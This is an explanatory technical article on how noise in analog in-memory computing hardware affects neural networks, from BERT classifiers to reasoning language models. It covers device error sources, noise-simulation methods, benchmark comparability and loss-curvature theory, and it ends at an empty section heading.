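# How well neural networks tolerate noisy weights on analog hardware, from BERT classifiers to reasoning models

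## What is analog in-memory computing, and how does it disturb a network's weights?

Analog in-memory computing (AIMC) runs neural networks on chips that store weights as physical quantities, usually electrical conductances, and do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. It can use far less energy than a graphics processor because it doesn't have to move the weights between memory and a processor. However, no memory device holds exactly the value it should, so the network on the chip differs slightly from the trained network. Engineers want to know how much of that difference a network can tolerate, and whether the answers they found for small text classifiers also hold for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

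Most of the work in a neural network is one operation, repeated. A layer receives a list of numbers, the input vector x, and holds a table of numbers that training has settled, the weight matrix W. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

Computing all of a layer's outputs takes one matrix-vector product. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that is 262,144 multiplications and nearly as many additions. An ordinary processor stores the weights in one place and multiplies in another, so it must move each weight before using it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, note that moving the weights can take more time and energy than the arithmetic, especially when the chip serves few requests at once and so uses each fetched weight in only a few multiplications.

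### How a tile multiplies

The basic unit of an analog chip is the tile, a grid of memory devices that holds one block of a weight matrix. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical tile with 512 rows and 512 columns. Each input drives a row, and each column produces an output.

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage pulse. In this design, every pulse has the same strength, 0.2 volts, and the size of the number sets how long the pulse lasts, up to 127 nanoseconds. The sign of the number sets the direction of the voltage. Each device on the row then passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law). The currents from all the devices in a column flow into one wire and add up (Kirchhoff's current law). At the end of the column, an analog-to-digital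 converter (ADC) collects the current over the whole pulse and turns the total into a digital number. All 262,144 multiplications happen at once. When a matrix is too large for one tile, the designers split it over several, and digital circuits add the partial results.

Weights are often negative but conductances cannot be, so each weight needs a pair of devices, with the negative device's current subtracted from the positive device's. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.6 and the devices go up to 25 microsiemens (µS; a device of 1 µS passes a millionth of an ampere per volt). A weight of 0.3 then becomes 12.5 µS on the positive device and roughly zero on the negative one. For a weight of −0.3, the two values are swapped. Some chips use four devices per weight to average out part of the error.

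Several kinds of memory can do this job. Phase-change memory (PCM) uses a speck of material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass, placed between two electrodes. A short, strong pulse melts part of the speck, which then cools too fast to crystallise, and gentler pulses turn the glass back into crystal. The size of the glassy region sets the conductance, which can be varied almost continuously. Resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM) grows and shrinks a conducting filament, and flash memory traps charge in a transistor. Designers have also built tiles from SRAM, the fast memory inside ordinary processors, but its cells take up too much room for a large network. IBM's laboratories, which have published much of the work on noise in these chips, mostly use phase-change memory, whose errors are probably the best documented.

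In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) measured 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt on a working chip with 64 tiles of 256 by 256 weights. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) reached up to 12.4 on the same measure with a chip of 34 tiles and 35 million devices, though it relies on outside hardware for some of the digital work a finished product would need. The much larger figure often cited, 40 to 140 times the efficiency of a graphics processor, comes from a simulated system compared with Nvidia's A100 from 2020, so the margin over current processors should be smaller.

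### Where the errors come from

The first error arises when the chip writes the weights. A pulse never changes a device's conductance by exactly the intended amount, so the programming circuit reads the result, applies a corrective pulse and repeats until the device is close enough. The remaining error is called programming noise. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, programmed 10,000 phase-change devices to each of eleven target values and found a spread (standard deviation) below 1.2 µS at every target, on a scale that ran to 25 µS. The error does not shrink in proportion to the weight. By the fitted curve that simulations commonly use for such devices, one set to 25 µS typically misses by about 1.1 µS, or 4%, while one set to 2.5 µS misses by about 0.45 µS, or 18%. Small weights therefore have larger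 relative errors, and most weights in a trained network are small.

Reading a device also adds error. Two reads in quick succession give slightly different currents because the device and the circuits around it fluctuate. This read noise is strongest at low frequencies, so the current varies a little from one read to the next and by more over hours and days.

Then there is drift, which is marked in phase-change memory. The glassy region keeps relaxing after it forms, and the conductance falls along a power law:

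g(t) = g_prog (t / t_c)^(−v)

Here g_prog is the conductance measured at a reference time t_c shortly after programming, t is the time since programming, and v is the drift exponent, which varies between devices. Joshi and colleagues measured an average v of about 0.06. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) uses a fit to the same group's measurements, in which the average v ranges from 0.049 for high-conductance devices to 0.1 for low-conductance ones.

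With t_c at 20 seconds and v at 0.06, the device that started at 12.5 µS falls to 9.2 µS after an hour, 7.6 after a day and 6.2 after 30 days, so the weight of 0.3 has become about 0.15. Every tenfold increase in time removes another 13% of what remains, which is why so much of the loss comes early. Chips correct for the average loss by multiplying their outputs by a single factor, which would be enough if every device lost the same share. But devices drift at different rates. Of two others that also started at 12.5 µS, one with v at 0.05 ends the month at 6.9 µS and one with v at 0.07 ends at 5.5, so no single factor can correct both.

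Uncorrected drift can ruin a network's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues stored all 361,722 weights of an image classifier on a real phase-change chip and ran the rest of the network in software. Without correction, accuracy fell from 93.75% to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, within about 1,000 seconds. By the power law, the average device had lost only about a fifth of its conductance by then, but the loss occurs in every layer, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network.

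Newer devices drift much less. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) built a cell with a thin conducting film against the phase-change material. The film carries most of the read current past the glassy region. The cell's median drift exponent was 0.006, which would leave the example device at 11.6 µS after a month, and its read signal-to-noise ratio was four times that of the older cell. The test array had only 80 devices, so these results may not hold in a chip with millions.

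Some devices do not respond to programming and stay stuck at maximum conductance, at zero or somewhere in between. These stuck-at faults are rare on good chips. Le Gallo and colleagues could set more than 99% of the cells to both a low and a high state on 63 of their 64 tiles, and 98.4% on the last. But even a 1% failure rate would leave about 2,600 bad cells on a 512 by 512 tile, and a device stuck at 25 µS where the weight should be zero is off by more than twenty times the usual programming error.

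The wires in a tile have resistance too, so a device far from the end of its column sees a lower voltage than one close by and contributes too little current. The shortfall depends on how much current all the other devices draw, and therefore on the input. Simulations disagree about how much this matters. Spoon and colleagues treat it as negligible for 512 rows at a low read voltage. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, scaled their estimate of it up more than tenfold and saw no significant harm to the networks they simulated. Luquin and colleagues found it was the most significant circuit error, and that training a network with random noise prepared it poorly for this error. The first two studies rely on approximations, and Rasch and colleagues concede that their estimate, which averages the current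 over the pulse, can be about five times too low. Luquin and colleagues follow the current nanosecond by nanosecond, so their model deserves more trust on the size of the voltage loss, but it does not settle how much that loss harms a whole network.

The last errors come from the converters at both ends. An 8-bit DAC rounds each input to one of about 255 values and clips whatever lies outside its fixed range. The ADC does the same to the outputs. In the tile that Spoon and colleagues simulate, ten full-strength inputs, each multiplied by a full-strength weight, already fill the output range, although the tile has 512 rows. This works because most weights and inputs are small and because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. A wider range would clip less but round more coarsely. Better converters would reduce both errors, but Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) point out in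 *Analog Foundation Models* that the power and chip area required grow exponentially with analog precision.

When Rasch and colleagues simulate a tile with all of these errors except drift and stuck devices, its products are off by about 15%, roughly the error a digital chip would make if it rounded its weights or inputs to 4 bits.

### Errors that stay and errors that change

Rounding weights to 4 bits is a useful comparison for the size of the analog error, but unlike a digital chip's rounding error, the analog error varies from run to run and from chip to chip.

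Programming errors and stuck devices stay the same until someone rewrites the tile. Every product the tile computes uses the same wrong weights, so repeating a product and averaging the results doesn't reduce these errors. A second chip programmed with the same network has different wrong weights. The set of wrong weights on one programmed chip is called its error map.

The fast part of read noise and the electronic noise at the end of each column change with every read. Averaging a hundred reads cuts this noise tenfold but takes a hundred times the read energy. Errors from wire losses, rounding and clipping are deterministic. They vary with the input, but the same input on the same weights always gives the same error.

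Drift and the slow part of read noise fall between these cases, and researchers classify them differently. Büchel and colleagues count both as dynamic because they change with time. Rasch and colleagues apply them once before a test, hold the weights fixed throughout, and redraw only the fast noise at each product. The second treatment is closer to what happens on a chip that answers a question in seconds or minutes. A month after programming, one more minute of drift changes a conductance by about a millionth. In the read-noise model from the same simulations, the example device's conductance is by then about 0.9 µS away from the value drift alone would give, while two reads 25 microseconds apart differ by only about 0.3 µS. Most of the read noise is therefore effectively part of the error map, at least while the model works on a single answer.

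### Classifiers, language models and reasoning models

How often a network uses the same faulty weights depends on the type of network. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

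Analog tiles suit the parts with fixed weights. These are the matrices that turn each token's vector into the queries, keys and values used by attention, the matrix that processes the result of attention, and the large feed-forward matrices. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and then uses the result to multiply the values. Both factors in these products depend on the text, so an analog chip would have to reprogram its devices for every input, which is slow and wears them out. Digital circuits therefore compute these products, along with the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), the normalisation steps and usually the first and last layers of the model. Device noise affects attention only through the queries, keys and values, which the analog tiles compute.

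BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder classifier. It takes in a whole sentence at once, passes it through its layers a single time and gives one label, such as whether the sentence is grammatical, without feeding any output back in as input. In that single pass it still uses each weight once per token, about 126 times for one input in the test Rasch and colleagues ran.

An autoregressive language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again, so an odd choice at one step becomes part of the input at every later step. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before answering.

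The word "reasoning" in a test's name doesn't show whether the model has to classify or generate text. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of hardware faults in language models, groups its reasoning tests under classification because the model only has to choose among given options, which it can do without writing out any reasoning. The study counts worked mathematics and code as generation.

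These models also differ in size, which limits what researchers can measure on real chips. Rasch and colleagues simulated BERT with 85 million of its weights on analog tiles, which took 486 tiles of 512 by 512. The 64-tile chip of Le Gallo and colleagues holds 4.2 million weights, so BERT would fill about twenty such chips, and a language model with three billion weights would fill more than seven hundred. Nearly everything known about device noise in large language models therefore comes from simulations that use noise measured on much smaller sets of real devices.

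## How is tolerance to noise measured, and when can two results be compared?

In a simulation, researchers choose the noise they add. They usually summarise it in one number, the noise level, and report accuracy at several levels. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, tested a small language model at levels from 0.005 to 0.02. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested larger ones at levels up to 0.3 and gave 0.15 as the level for their own flash-memory chips. The two papers use different units, so the higher levels in the second don't necessarily mean stronger noise.

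### Three ways to simulate a noisy weight

Wu and colleagues use peak-scaled noise, in which the typical error is a fixed fraction of the largest weight in a group:

noisy W_ij = W_ij + σ × max|W| × z_ij

Here σ is the noise level, max|W| is the size of the largest weight in the group, and z_ij is drawn separately for each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their group is a block of 64 by 64 weights. Büchel and colleagues use the same formula when they train language models for analog chips, with a column as the group and σ between 0.02 and 0.03. The formula reflects how a chip stores weights. The largest weight in a group sets the scale, so an error of half a microsiemens is the same fraction of that weight wherever it occurs.

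Feng and colleagues use proportional noise, in which each weight's typical error is a fixed fraction of that weight:

noisy W_ij = W_ij × (1 + σ z_ij)

In the simulations, small weights get small errors and a weight of zero gets none. The researchers calibrated a more general formula, with a typical error of k|W_ij| + b, against errors measured on their chips, but dropped the constant b for the simulations. Phase-change memory does have such a constant, so a device set close to zero still misses its target by about 0.26 µS.

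Fitted noise takes the typical error from measurements of real devices. For programming noise in phase-change memory, Rasch and colleagues use the curve

s(g) = 0.263 + 1.965 (g/g_max) − 1.173 (g/g_max)²

in microsiemens, where g is the target conductance and g_max is the highest one, 25 µS. The error grows with the weight, as in proportional noise, but never reaches zero. Similar fits supply the drift and the read noise.

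IBM's open-source simulator, which Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit*, offers all three kinds as settings for the noise it adds during training. For the final test, it normally switches that noise off and applies a separate noise model, such as the fitted one. Readers therefore can't tell from a training level, such as the 0.02 to 0.03 of Büchel and colleagues, how noisy the simulated chip was during testing.

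### Converting a noise level into an output error

The usual common measure is the MVM error (MVM stands for matrix-vector multiplication), the size of the error in a tile's output relative to the size of the correct output:

MVM error = average ‖ỹ − y‖ / average ‖y‖

Here y is the correct list of outputs, ỹ is the list the tile produces, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

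A noise level converts to an MVM error in a few steps. Let Δ_ij be the error in one weight. Output i then contains an unwanted term, Δ_i1 x_1 + … + Δ_in x_n. If the errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation s, the variance of this term is s² (x_1² + … + x_n²). The correct output is the same sum with weights in place of errors. If the weights have no particular relation to the inputs, its typical square is w_rms² (x_1² + … + x_n²), where w_rms is the root-mean-square weight. The inputs cancel, which leaves

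MVM error ≈ s / w_rms

For proportional noise, the MVM error equals σ, so a level of 0.15 gives an error of 15% whatever the weights are. For peak-scaled noise, the error is σ times the ratio of the largest weight to the root-mean-square weight. If the 4,096 weights of a 64 by 64 block follow a Gaussian distribution, this ratio is usually about 3.8, so the highest level that Wu and colleagues tested, 0.02, gives an error of 0.02 × 3.8 = 7.6%. On such weights, proportional noise at 0.15 is about twice as strong as peak-scaled noise at 0.02, although the levels differ by a factor of 7.5.

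Now suppose one weight in the block is an outlier, 20 times the root-mean-square value, and the other 4,095 are unchanged. Noise scaled to the largest weight increases on all of them, so the MVM error rises to 0.02 × 20 = 40%. Proportional noise still gives 15%, so the study with the lower noise level now has the larger error.

Outliers also raise the MVM error under the fitted curve, though by less. In the Gaussian block, with the largest weight at 25 µS, the root-mean-square weight is 6.6 µS and the typical programming error is about 0.63 µS, which gives an MVM error of about 10%. The outlier lowers the root-mean-square weight to 1.25 µS but the typical error only to about 0.34 µS, so the MVM error rises to about 27%.

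| Weights in a 64 by 64 block | Largest weight ÷ root-mean-square weight | MVM error, peak-scaled noise at 0.02 | MVM error, fitted programming noise | MVM error, proportional noise at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.8 | 7.6% | about 10% | 15% |
| Long-tailed (Laplace) | about 6 | about 12% | about 12% | 15% |
| Gaussian with one outlier | 20 | 40% | about 27% | 15% |

Rasch and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated tiles with weights drawn from distributions of different shapes. MVM error rose quickly as the tails grew longer. This happens partly because one large weight leaves the others producing weak currents, which use little of the converter's range. Based on this observation, Karfakis and Gupta's method for running models without retraining spreads out large weights before programming the chip.

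The error also depends on how many weights share a scale. With Gaussian weights and a noise level of 0.02, the MVM error is about 6.4% if each column of 512 weights has its own scale and about 9.4% if a whole 512 by 512 tile shares one. With separate column scales, an outlier increases the error only in its own column. Some researchers clip the outliers instead. Rasch and colleagues clipped weights at 2.5 standard deviations before putting an unmodified network on the simulated tile. Clipping lowers the noise on the remaining weights but alters the clipped ones, and on Gaussian weights this threshold alone causes an MVM error of about 5%.

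### Comparing with IBM's standard tile

The 15% MVM error of IBM's standard simulated tile is a useful reference point. Rasch and colleagues computed it with Gaussian weights and random inputs, the conditions under which the conversion works best. Programming noise alone causes an error of about 10%, according to the fitted curve. One second after programming, slow read noise adds about 7.5% and fast read noise about 3%. Independent errors add as squares, so the three together come to about 13%, the figure Le Gallo and colleagues give for that time in their tutorial.

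For comparison, rounding a Gaussian block to 4 bits gives an MVM error of about 16%, and rounding to 5 bits gives about 7%. Proportional noise at 0.15 is therefore close to both 4-bit precision and IBM's tile, while peak-scaled noise at 0.02 on Gaussian blocks is closer to 5 bits. Karfakis and Gupta put the effective precision of the weights in their simulations at about 4 bits one day after programming. The weights of Qwen3 0.6B, the main model that Wu and colleagues tested, are public, so anyone can calculate the actual ratios of its blocks and use them instead of the Gaussian estimate.

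The conversion has limits because real inputs are not random. In an image classifier and in the language model Qwen3 1.7B, Karfakis and Gupta found that a component shared by every input makes up between a quarter and a third of the squared size of a layer's input. On a given programmed chip, that component always produces the same output error, which behaves more like a constant offset than like noise.

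The same MVM error can also reduce accuracy by different amounts, depending on its source. Rasch and colleagues increased one source of error at a time until the total MVM error reached 20%, and errors at the converters reduced accuracy far more than errors in the weights. MVM error is therefore a fair way to compare one simulation of weight noise with another, but a poor way to compare weight noise with a coarse converter.

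### Normalised accuracy and iso-accuracy

The same loss of accuracy can be large on one test and small on another. A fall from 90% to 85% is an eighth of the way to guessing on a test with two possible answers, and a sixteenth of the way on a test with ten. Rasch and colleagues correct for this with a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = 1 − (noisy error − clean error) / (chance error − clean error)

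Clean error is the error rate of the same network on exact digital hardware, and chance error is the error rate of guessing. A score of 100% means the noise did not increase the error, and 0% means the network does no better than guessing. In the example, the scores are 87.5% and about 94%. Rasch and colleagues call a network iso-accurate if it scores above 99% one hour after programming.

Normalised accuracy depends heavily on the chance error used to calculate it. One test asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the published scores imply a chance error of about 66%. But about two thirds of the sentence pairs do match, so a network that always answers yes gets only about 32% wrong. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had an error of 31.5% on this test when run on the simulated tile without retraining. It had probably stopped distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones,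 yet its normalised accuracy was 67.8%. With a chance error of 32%, ALBERT's normalised accuracy would be close to zero, and BERT's would fall from 97.3% to about 92%.

Studies also differ in what they compare the noisy network with. Rasch and colleagues report the extra noise that lowers performance by another 1% relative to the network on the standard tile, which is already noisy. Feng and colleagues set a limit of a 2% relative increase in loss over the clean model, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Karfakis and Gupta report the gap to clean accuracy in percentage points. A threshold from one of these studies can't be compared with a threshold from another without recalculating both.

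### How many chips, and how old

Each simulated programming of a chip draws a new error map, and accuracy varies from map to map, so one run estimates the accuracy of one chip. Le Gallo and colleagues recommend at least 10 repeats and typically use 25. Rasch and colleagues used 15 to 25 for each trained network, Karfakis and Gupta used three or ten in their comparisons with trained models, Wu and colleagues used five, and Feng and colleagues used three in their main test. Using fewer repeats is understandable for large models, which take far longer to test, but it makes the average less certain and gives little information about the worst chips.

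Error bars from different papers can mislead when compared directly, because they may show different quantities. Rasch and colleagues report the standard error of the mean, which shrinks as the number of repeats grows. For BERT on the sentence-pair test, it was 0.23 points over 24 repeats, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between chips. Karfakis and Gupta report the standard deviation, so their error bars are wider for the same amount of variation.

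Wu and colleagues also had the model answer every question eight times in each run. The extra answers show how much random word choice affects the results, but they all come from the same chip, so they can't replace more error maps. Feng and colleagues separate the two kinds of randomness by drawing one error map, holding it fixed for every question and every step of an answer, and letting the word choice vary independently.

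Time since programming matters most for phase-change memory. A result measured one second after programming includes almost no drift. In the fits that Rasch and colleagues use, a device at a quarter of full conductance has a spread of about 6% after an hour, 10% after a day and 16% after a year, even with average drift corrected. They test at one second, one hour, one day and one year, whereas Karfakis and Gupta mostly test after one day. Studies that add Gaussian noise only once don't model time, so their noise level has to represent some unstated time since programming.

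### Stuck devices and other gaps

Rasch and colleagues simulate stuck devices directly, by fixing randomly chosen conductances at faulty values. Wu and colleagues imitate stuck devices by flipping bits. Their model stores each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and seven bits (the mantissa) that set its exact value. They flip each mantissa bit with a probability of 1% and leave the sign and exponent unchanged, so a weight always changes by less than a factor of two. In their example, 0.028 becomes about 0.0295.

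A stuck analog device differs from a flipped bit because its conductance has nothing to do with the weight it should hold. By the same conversion as before, the bit flips cause an MVM error of about 4%. If 1% of the weights in a Gaussian block were stuck, the error would be about 10% for weights stuck at zero and about 30% for weights stuck at maximum conductance. A "1% fault rate" in the study by Wu and colleagues is therefore much milder than 1% of devices failing on a chip.

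Simulations also differ in the errors they include. Wu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues in their main simulations, disturb the weights but leave out the converters. Büchel and colleagues add 8-bit rounding at the inputs and outputs of each tile. The standard tile of Rasch and colleagues is the most complete of these. However, it assumes Gaussian errors, treats each column separately and models only the device in each pair that holds the weight, treating the other as exactly zero. Feng and colleagues also ran the matrix products of some of their models on 16 real chips, with the remaining steps on digital hardware. That test includes the chips' actual errors, but only for one type of flash memory.

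### Choosing an answer or writing one

The last difference is how a benchmark turns a model's output into a score. Karfakis and Gupta test language models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and the easy and hard parts of ARC (school science). They use likelihood scoring, in which the model reads the question with each possible answer and the answer it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. The model writes nothing, so its own mistakes can't enter the text it reads. In effect this is classification. Loss on a fixed text is similar, because the model always predicts the next word from the correct text so far.

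In free-generation tests, the model writes its own answer. A common example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues let the model write out a solution, then use a program to extract the final number. The score therefore depends on every token the model wrote, whether it reached an answer, and whether the program could find that answer.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are not always scored by likelihood. Wu and colleagues have the model write its answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Generated answers can also be scored in several ways. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, their clean model scores 51.5% averaged over its eight attempts and 78.0% on pass@8, which by the usual definition gives credit if any of the eight is right.

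The accuracy a model can get by guessing also differs between tests. PIQA, which Feng and colleagues use alongside GSM8K, asks the model to choose between two ways of doing an everyday task, so guessing gives 50%, compared with close to zero on GSM8K. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on both, the model has lost a third of its advantage over guessing on PIQA but only an eighth on GSM8K. Comparing raw losses therefore makes the model look more tolerant of noise on PIQA than it is.

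## Why can a trained network work at all with inexact weights?

A matrix product on IBM's standard simulated tile is off by about 15%, but most of that error did not affect the predicted labels when Rasch and colleagues put BERT on such tiles without retraining it. An hour after programming, BERT's error rate on the sentence-pair test was 16.0%, up from 14.6%.

### Independent errors partly cancel

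One output of a tile with 512 inputs is a sum of 512 contributions, each a weight times an input. Suppose every contribution has size 1 and every weight has its own random error of 10%. Some errors raise the sum and others lower it, so they largely cancel, and their total is typically 0.1 × √512 ≈ 2.3. If they all had the same sign, the total would be about 51.

An error of 2.3 matters less when the correct output is larger. If all 512 contributions are positive, the output is 512 and the error is 0.4%. If their signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, as the errors do, so the output is typically about 23 and the error is 10%, the same as for a single weight. With 60% of the contributions positive and 40% negative, the output is about 102 and the error is 2.2%. Summation therefore reduces the relative error of strong outputs, which occur when the input matches a unit's weights,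 but does little for weak ones. The 15% figure for the tile comes from random weights and inputs, which is the unfavourable case.

Errors can also cancel in the next layer. Different columns have independent weight errors, so the combined error in 512 outputs points in a random direction, and only about 1/√512 of its length lies along any one direction. A 15% error in the outputs becomes an error of about 15% / √512, or 0.7%, in a next-layer unit whose weights line up with the correct outputs. This helps less when later layers depend on many directions.

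Averaging does not reduce errors that a whole column shares. If the converter at the end of a column reads 10% low, the output is 10% low however many inputs there are, even where independent errors would have left an error of 0.4%. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, calculated this difference for noise in neuron outputs. When a layer of 200 neurons feeds the next through equal connections, averaging cuts the variance of independent noise by a factor of 200 but leaves the variance of shared noise unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to noise in weights.

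Weight errors are also milder than some other errors because they multiply the input. Rasch and colleagues point out that a weight error has no effect when the input is zero, whereas noise in the electronics at the end of a column is present whatever the input. This may partly explain why converter errors did more harm than weight errors in their tests.

### Flat and sharp solutions

The next step is to relate weight errors to the loss of the whole network. Let Δ_i be the error in weight i. For small errors, a second-order expansion gives

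L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ_i g_i Δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij Δ_i Δ_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss along weight i, and H_ij is its curvature, the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Now average over many programmed chips. If the errors are independent and average zero, the slope terms drop out, and so does every curvature term that pairs two different weights. What remains is

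expected rise in loss ≈ ½ Σ_i s_i² H_ii

where s_i is the standard deviation of the error in weight i. With a million weights, an error of 0.01 in each and an average curvature of 0.002, the loss rises by 0.1. With a tenth of the curvature it rises by 0.01. Doubling the noise quadruples the rise.

A minimum is a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) describes the usual intuition that a minimum is flat if the loss stays roughly the same in a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise.

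*Enhanced MLP performance and fault tolerance resulting from synaptic weight noise* (Murray and Edwards, 1994) expands the squared error of a small network in the same way, with analog chips in mind. Part of the curvature of the squared error is the square of the output's sensitivity to the weight, which is never negative. Training with noisy weights therefore penalises a network that relies heavily on any one weight and favours one that spreads the computation across many.

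Murray and Edwards tested the prediction in an earlier conference paper, *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. One network recognised letters and another found eyes in photographs. They trained 35 copies at each of five noise levels, up to 40% of each weight's size, and then deleted weights at random. The networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly. The result supports the idea, though the networks were tiny and Murray and Edwards concede that the expansion isn't accurate at 40% noise.

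In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network at a flat minimum needs less precise weights, is therefore simpler, and should do better on data it has not seen. Researchers have since disputed the last step. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compared many modern networks and found that sharpness was a poor predictor of accuracy on new data, especially for vision transformers. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases where the flattest solutions fail on new data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that sharper solutions can perform better. These results concern performance on new data with exact weights, so they don't affect the formula for the expected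 rise in loss.

Curvature alone can't measure robustness to weight noise, because it depends on how the layers are scaled. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying all the parameters of one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but cuts the curvature along the first layer's weights a hundredfold. On an analog chip, however, the largest weight in a group sets the size of the noise, so the noise variance in the first layer rises a hundredfold and the product of variance and curvature, s_i² H_ii, doesn't change. *SAMSON* (2022) reports that a sharpness measure that accounts for the range of each layer's weights correlates highly with robustness to weight noise.

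### When the noise is large

The expansion holds only for small errors. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far flatness helps with larger ones, using an image classifier with 100 classes and noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation and random-noise training. Sharpness-aware minimisation shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and trains the network to do well there, which favours solutions that are flat even in the worst direction. Random-noise training shifts the weights at random instead, which favours solutions that are flat on average.

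| Noise level in the test | Ordinary training | Best sharpness-aware result | Best random-noise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 53.6% | 61.4% |

Sharpness-aware training and training with random noise both beat ordinary training, but the first works better at low noise and the second at high noise. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two real kinds of memory, flash, which has small errors, and RRAM, whose errors are about ten times larger. Under ordinary training, accuracy also falls faster than the expansion would suggest. It drops 2.1 points at a noise level of 0.02, so a quadratic rule predicts a drop of about 13 points at 0.05, but the actual drop is 23. This is only a rough check because the expansion describes loss, not accuracy.

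In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise of the same absolute size to every weight of several large language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Scores on exam questions, mathematics and code stayed almost the same up to some noise level and then collapsed. The researchers call the stable region a basin. It was wider in larger models, while the scores of a Qwen model with half a billion weights declined smoothly.

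The basin's floor looks flat partly because the scoring counts each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used likelihoods instead, the curve was smooth. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because models inside the basin often wrote different sentences and still reached the correct answer. The noise they added also differed from real device noise, which depends on the size of the weights. The basin exists only for random errors. A shift of the same length in the worst direction destroyed the models' abilities at once, so these results don't apply to deliberately chosen weight errors.

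### The gap between the two highest scores

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Noise changes the label only if it closes the gap, or margin, between the top two scores. Suppose the scores are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.3, so the margin is 1.5. The softmax gives the top label a probability of 80%. If noise moves the scores to 3.4, 2.9 and 0.3, that probability falls to about 61% and the loss more than doubles, but the label stays the same.

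If noise adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.5 to each score, the error in the difference between the top two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. A margin of 1.5 is 2.1 times that, so the second label overtakes the first about 1.7% of the time. With a margin of 0.3, it does so about 34% of the time. Nearly all the changed labels therefore come from inputs on which the classifier was already close to undecided. An error shared by all the scores doesn't change the label, because the margin stays the same. This calculation covers one decision, but a model that writes text makes many in sequence.

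Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that small random changes to the weights of large pretrained language models often improve accuracy on a particular task. Improvements became more common as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, while small models mostly got worse. The largest gains came from testing thousands of altered copies and having the best 50 vote, which a chip with a single random error map can't do.

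In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random amount to each output score. On MATH-500, this raised a model with 7 billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for altered weights. This works because small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores, according to their first-order analysis. The margin is therefore the right quantity to examine for noise this small.

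Margins are less useful for predicting which network will tolerate more noise. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, derived a formula in which accuracy depends on the margin divided by the noise that reaches the scores. In the experiments, tolerance depended much less on margins than the formula implies. The amplification G, which measures how strongly the output probabilities change for a given relative noise on the weights and on the signals between layers, was a better predictor. In the networks that Tarawneh trained, accuracy fell halfway to chance, a far looser limit than iso-accuracy, at a noise level within about 15% of 1.45 / G.

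### Errors that grow through depth

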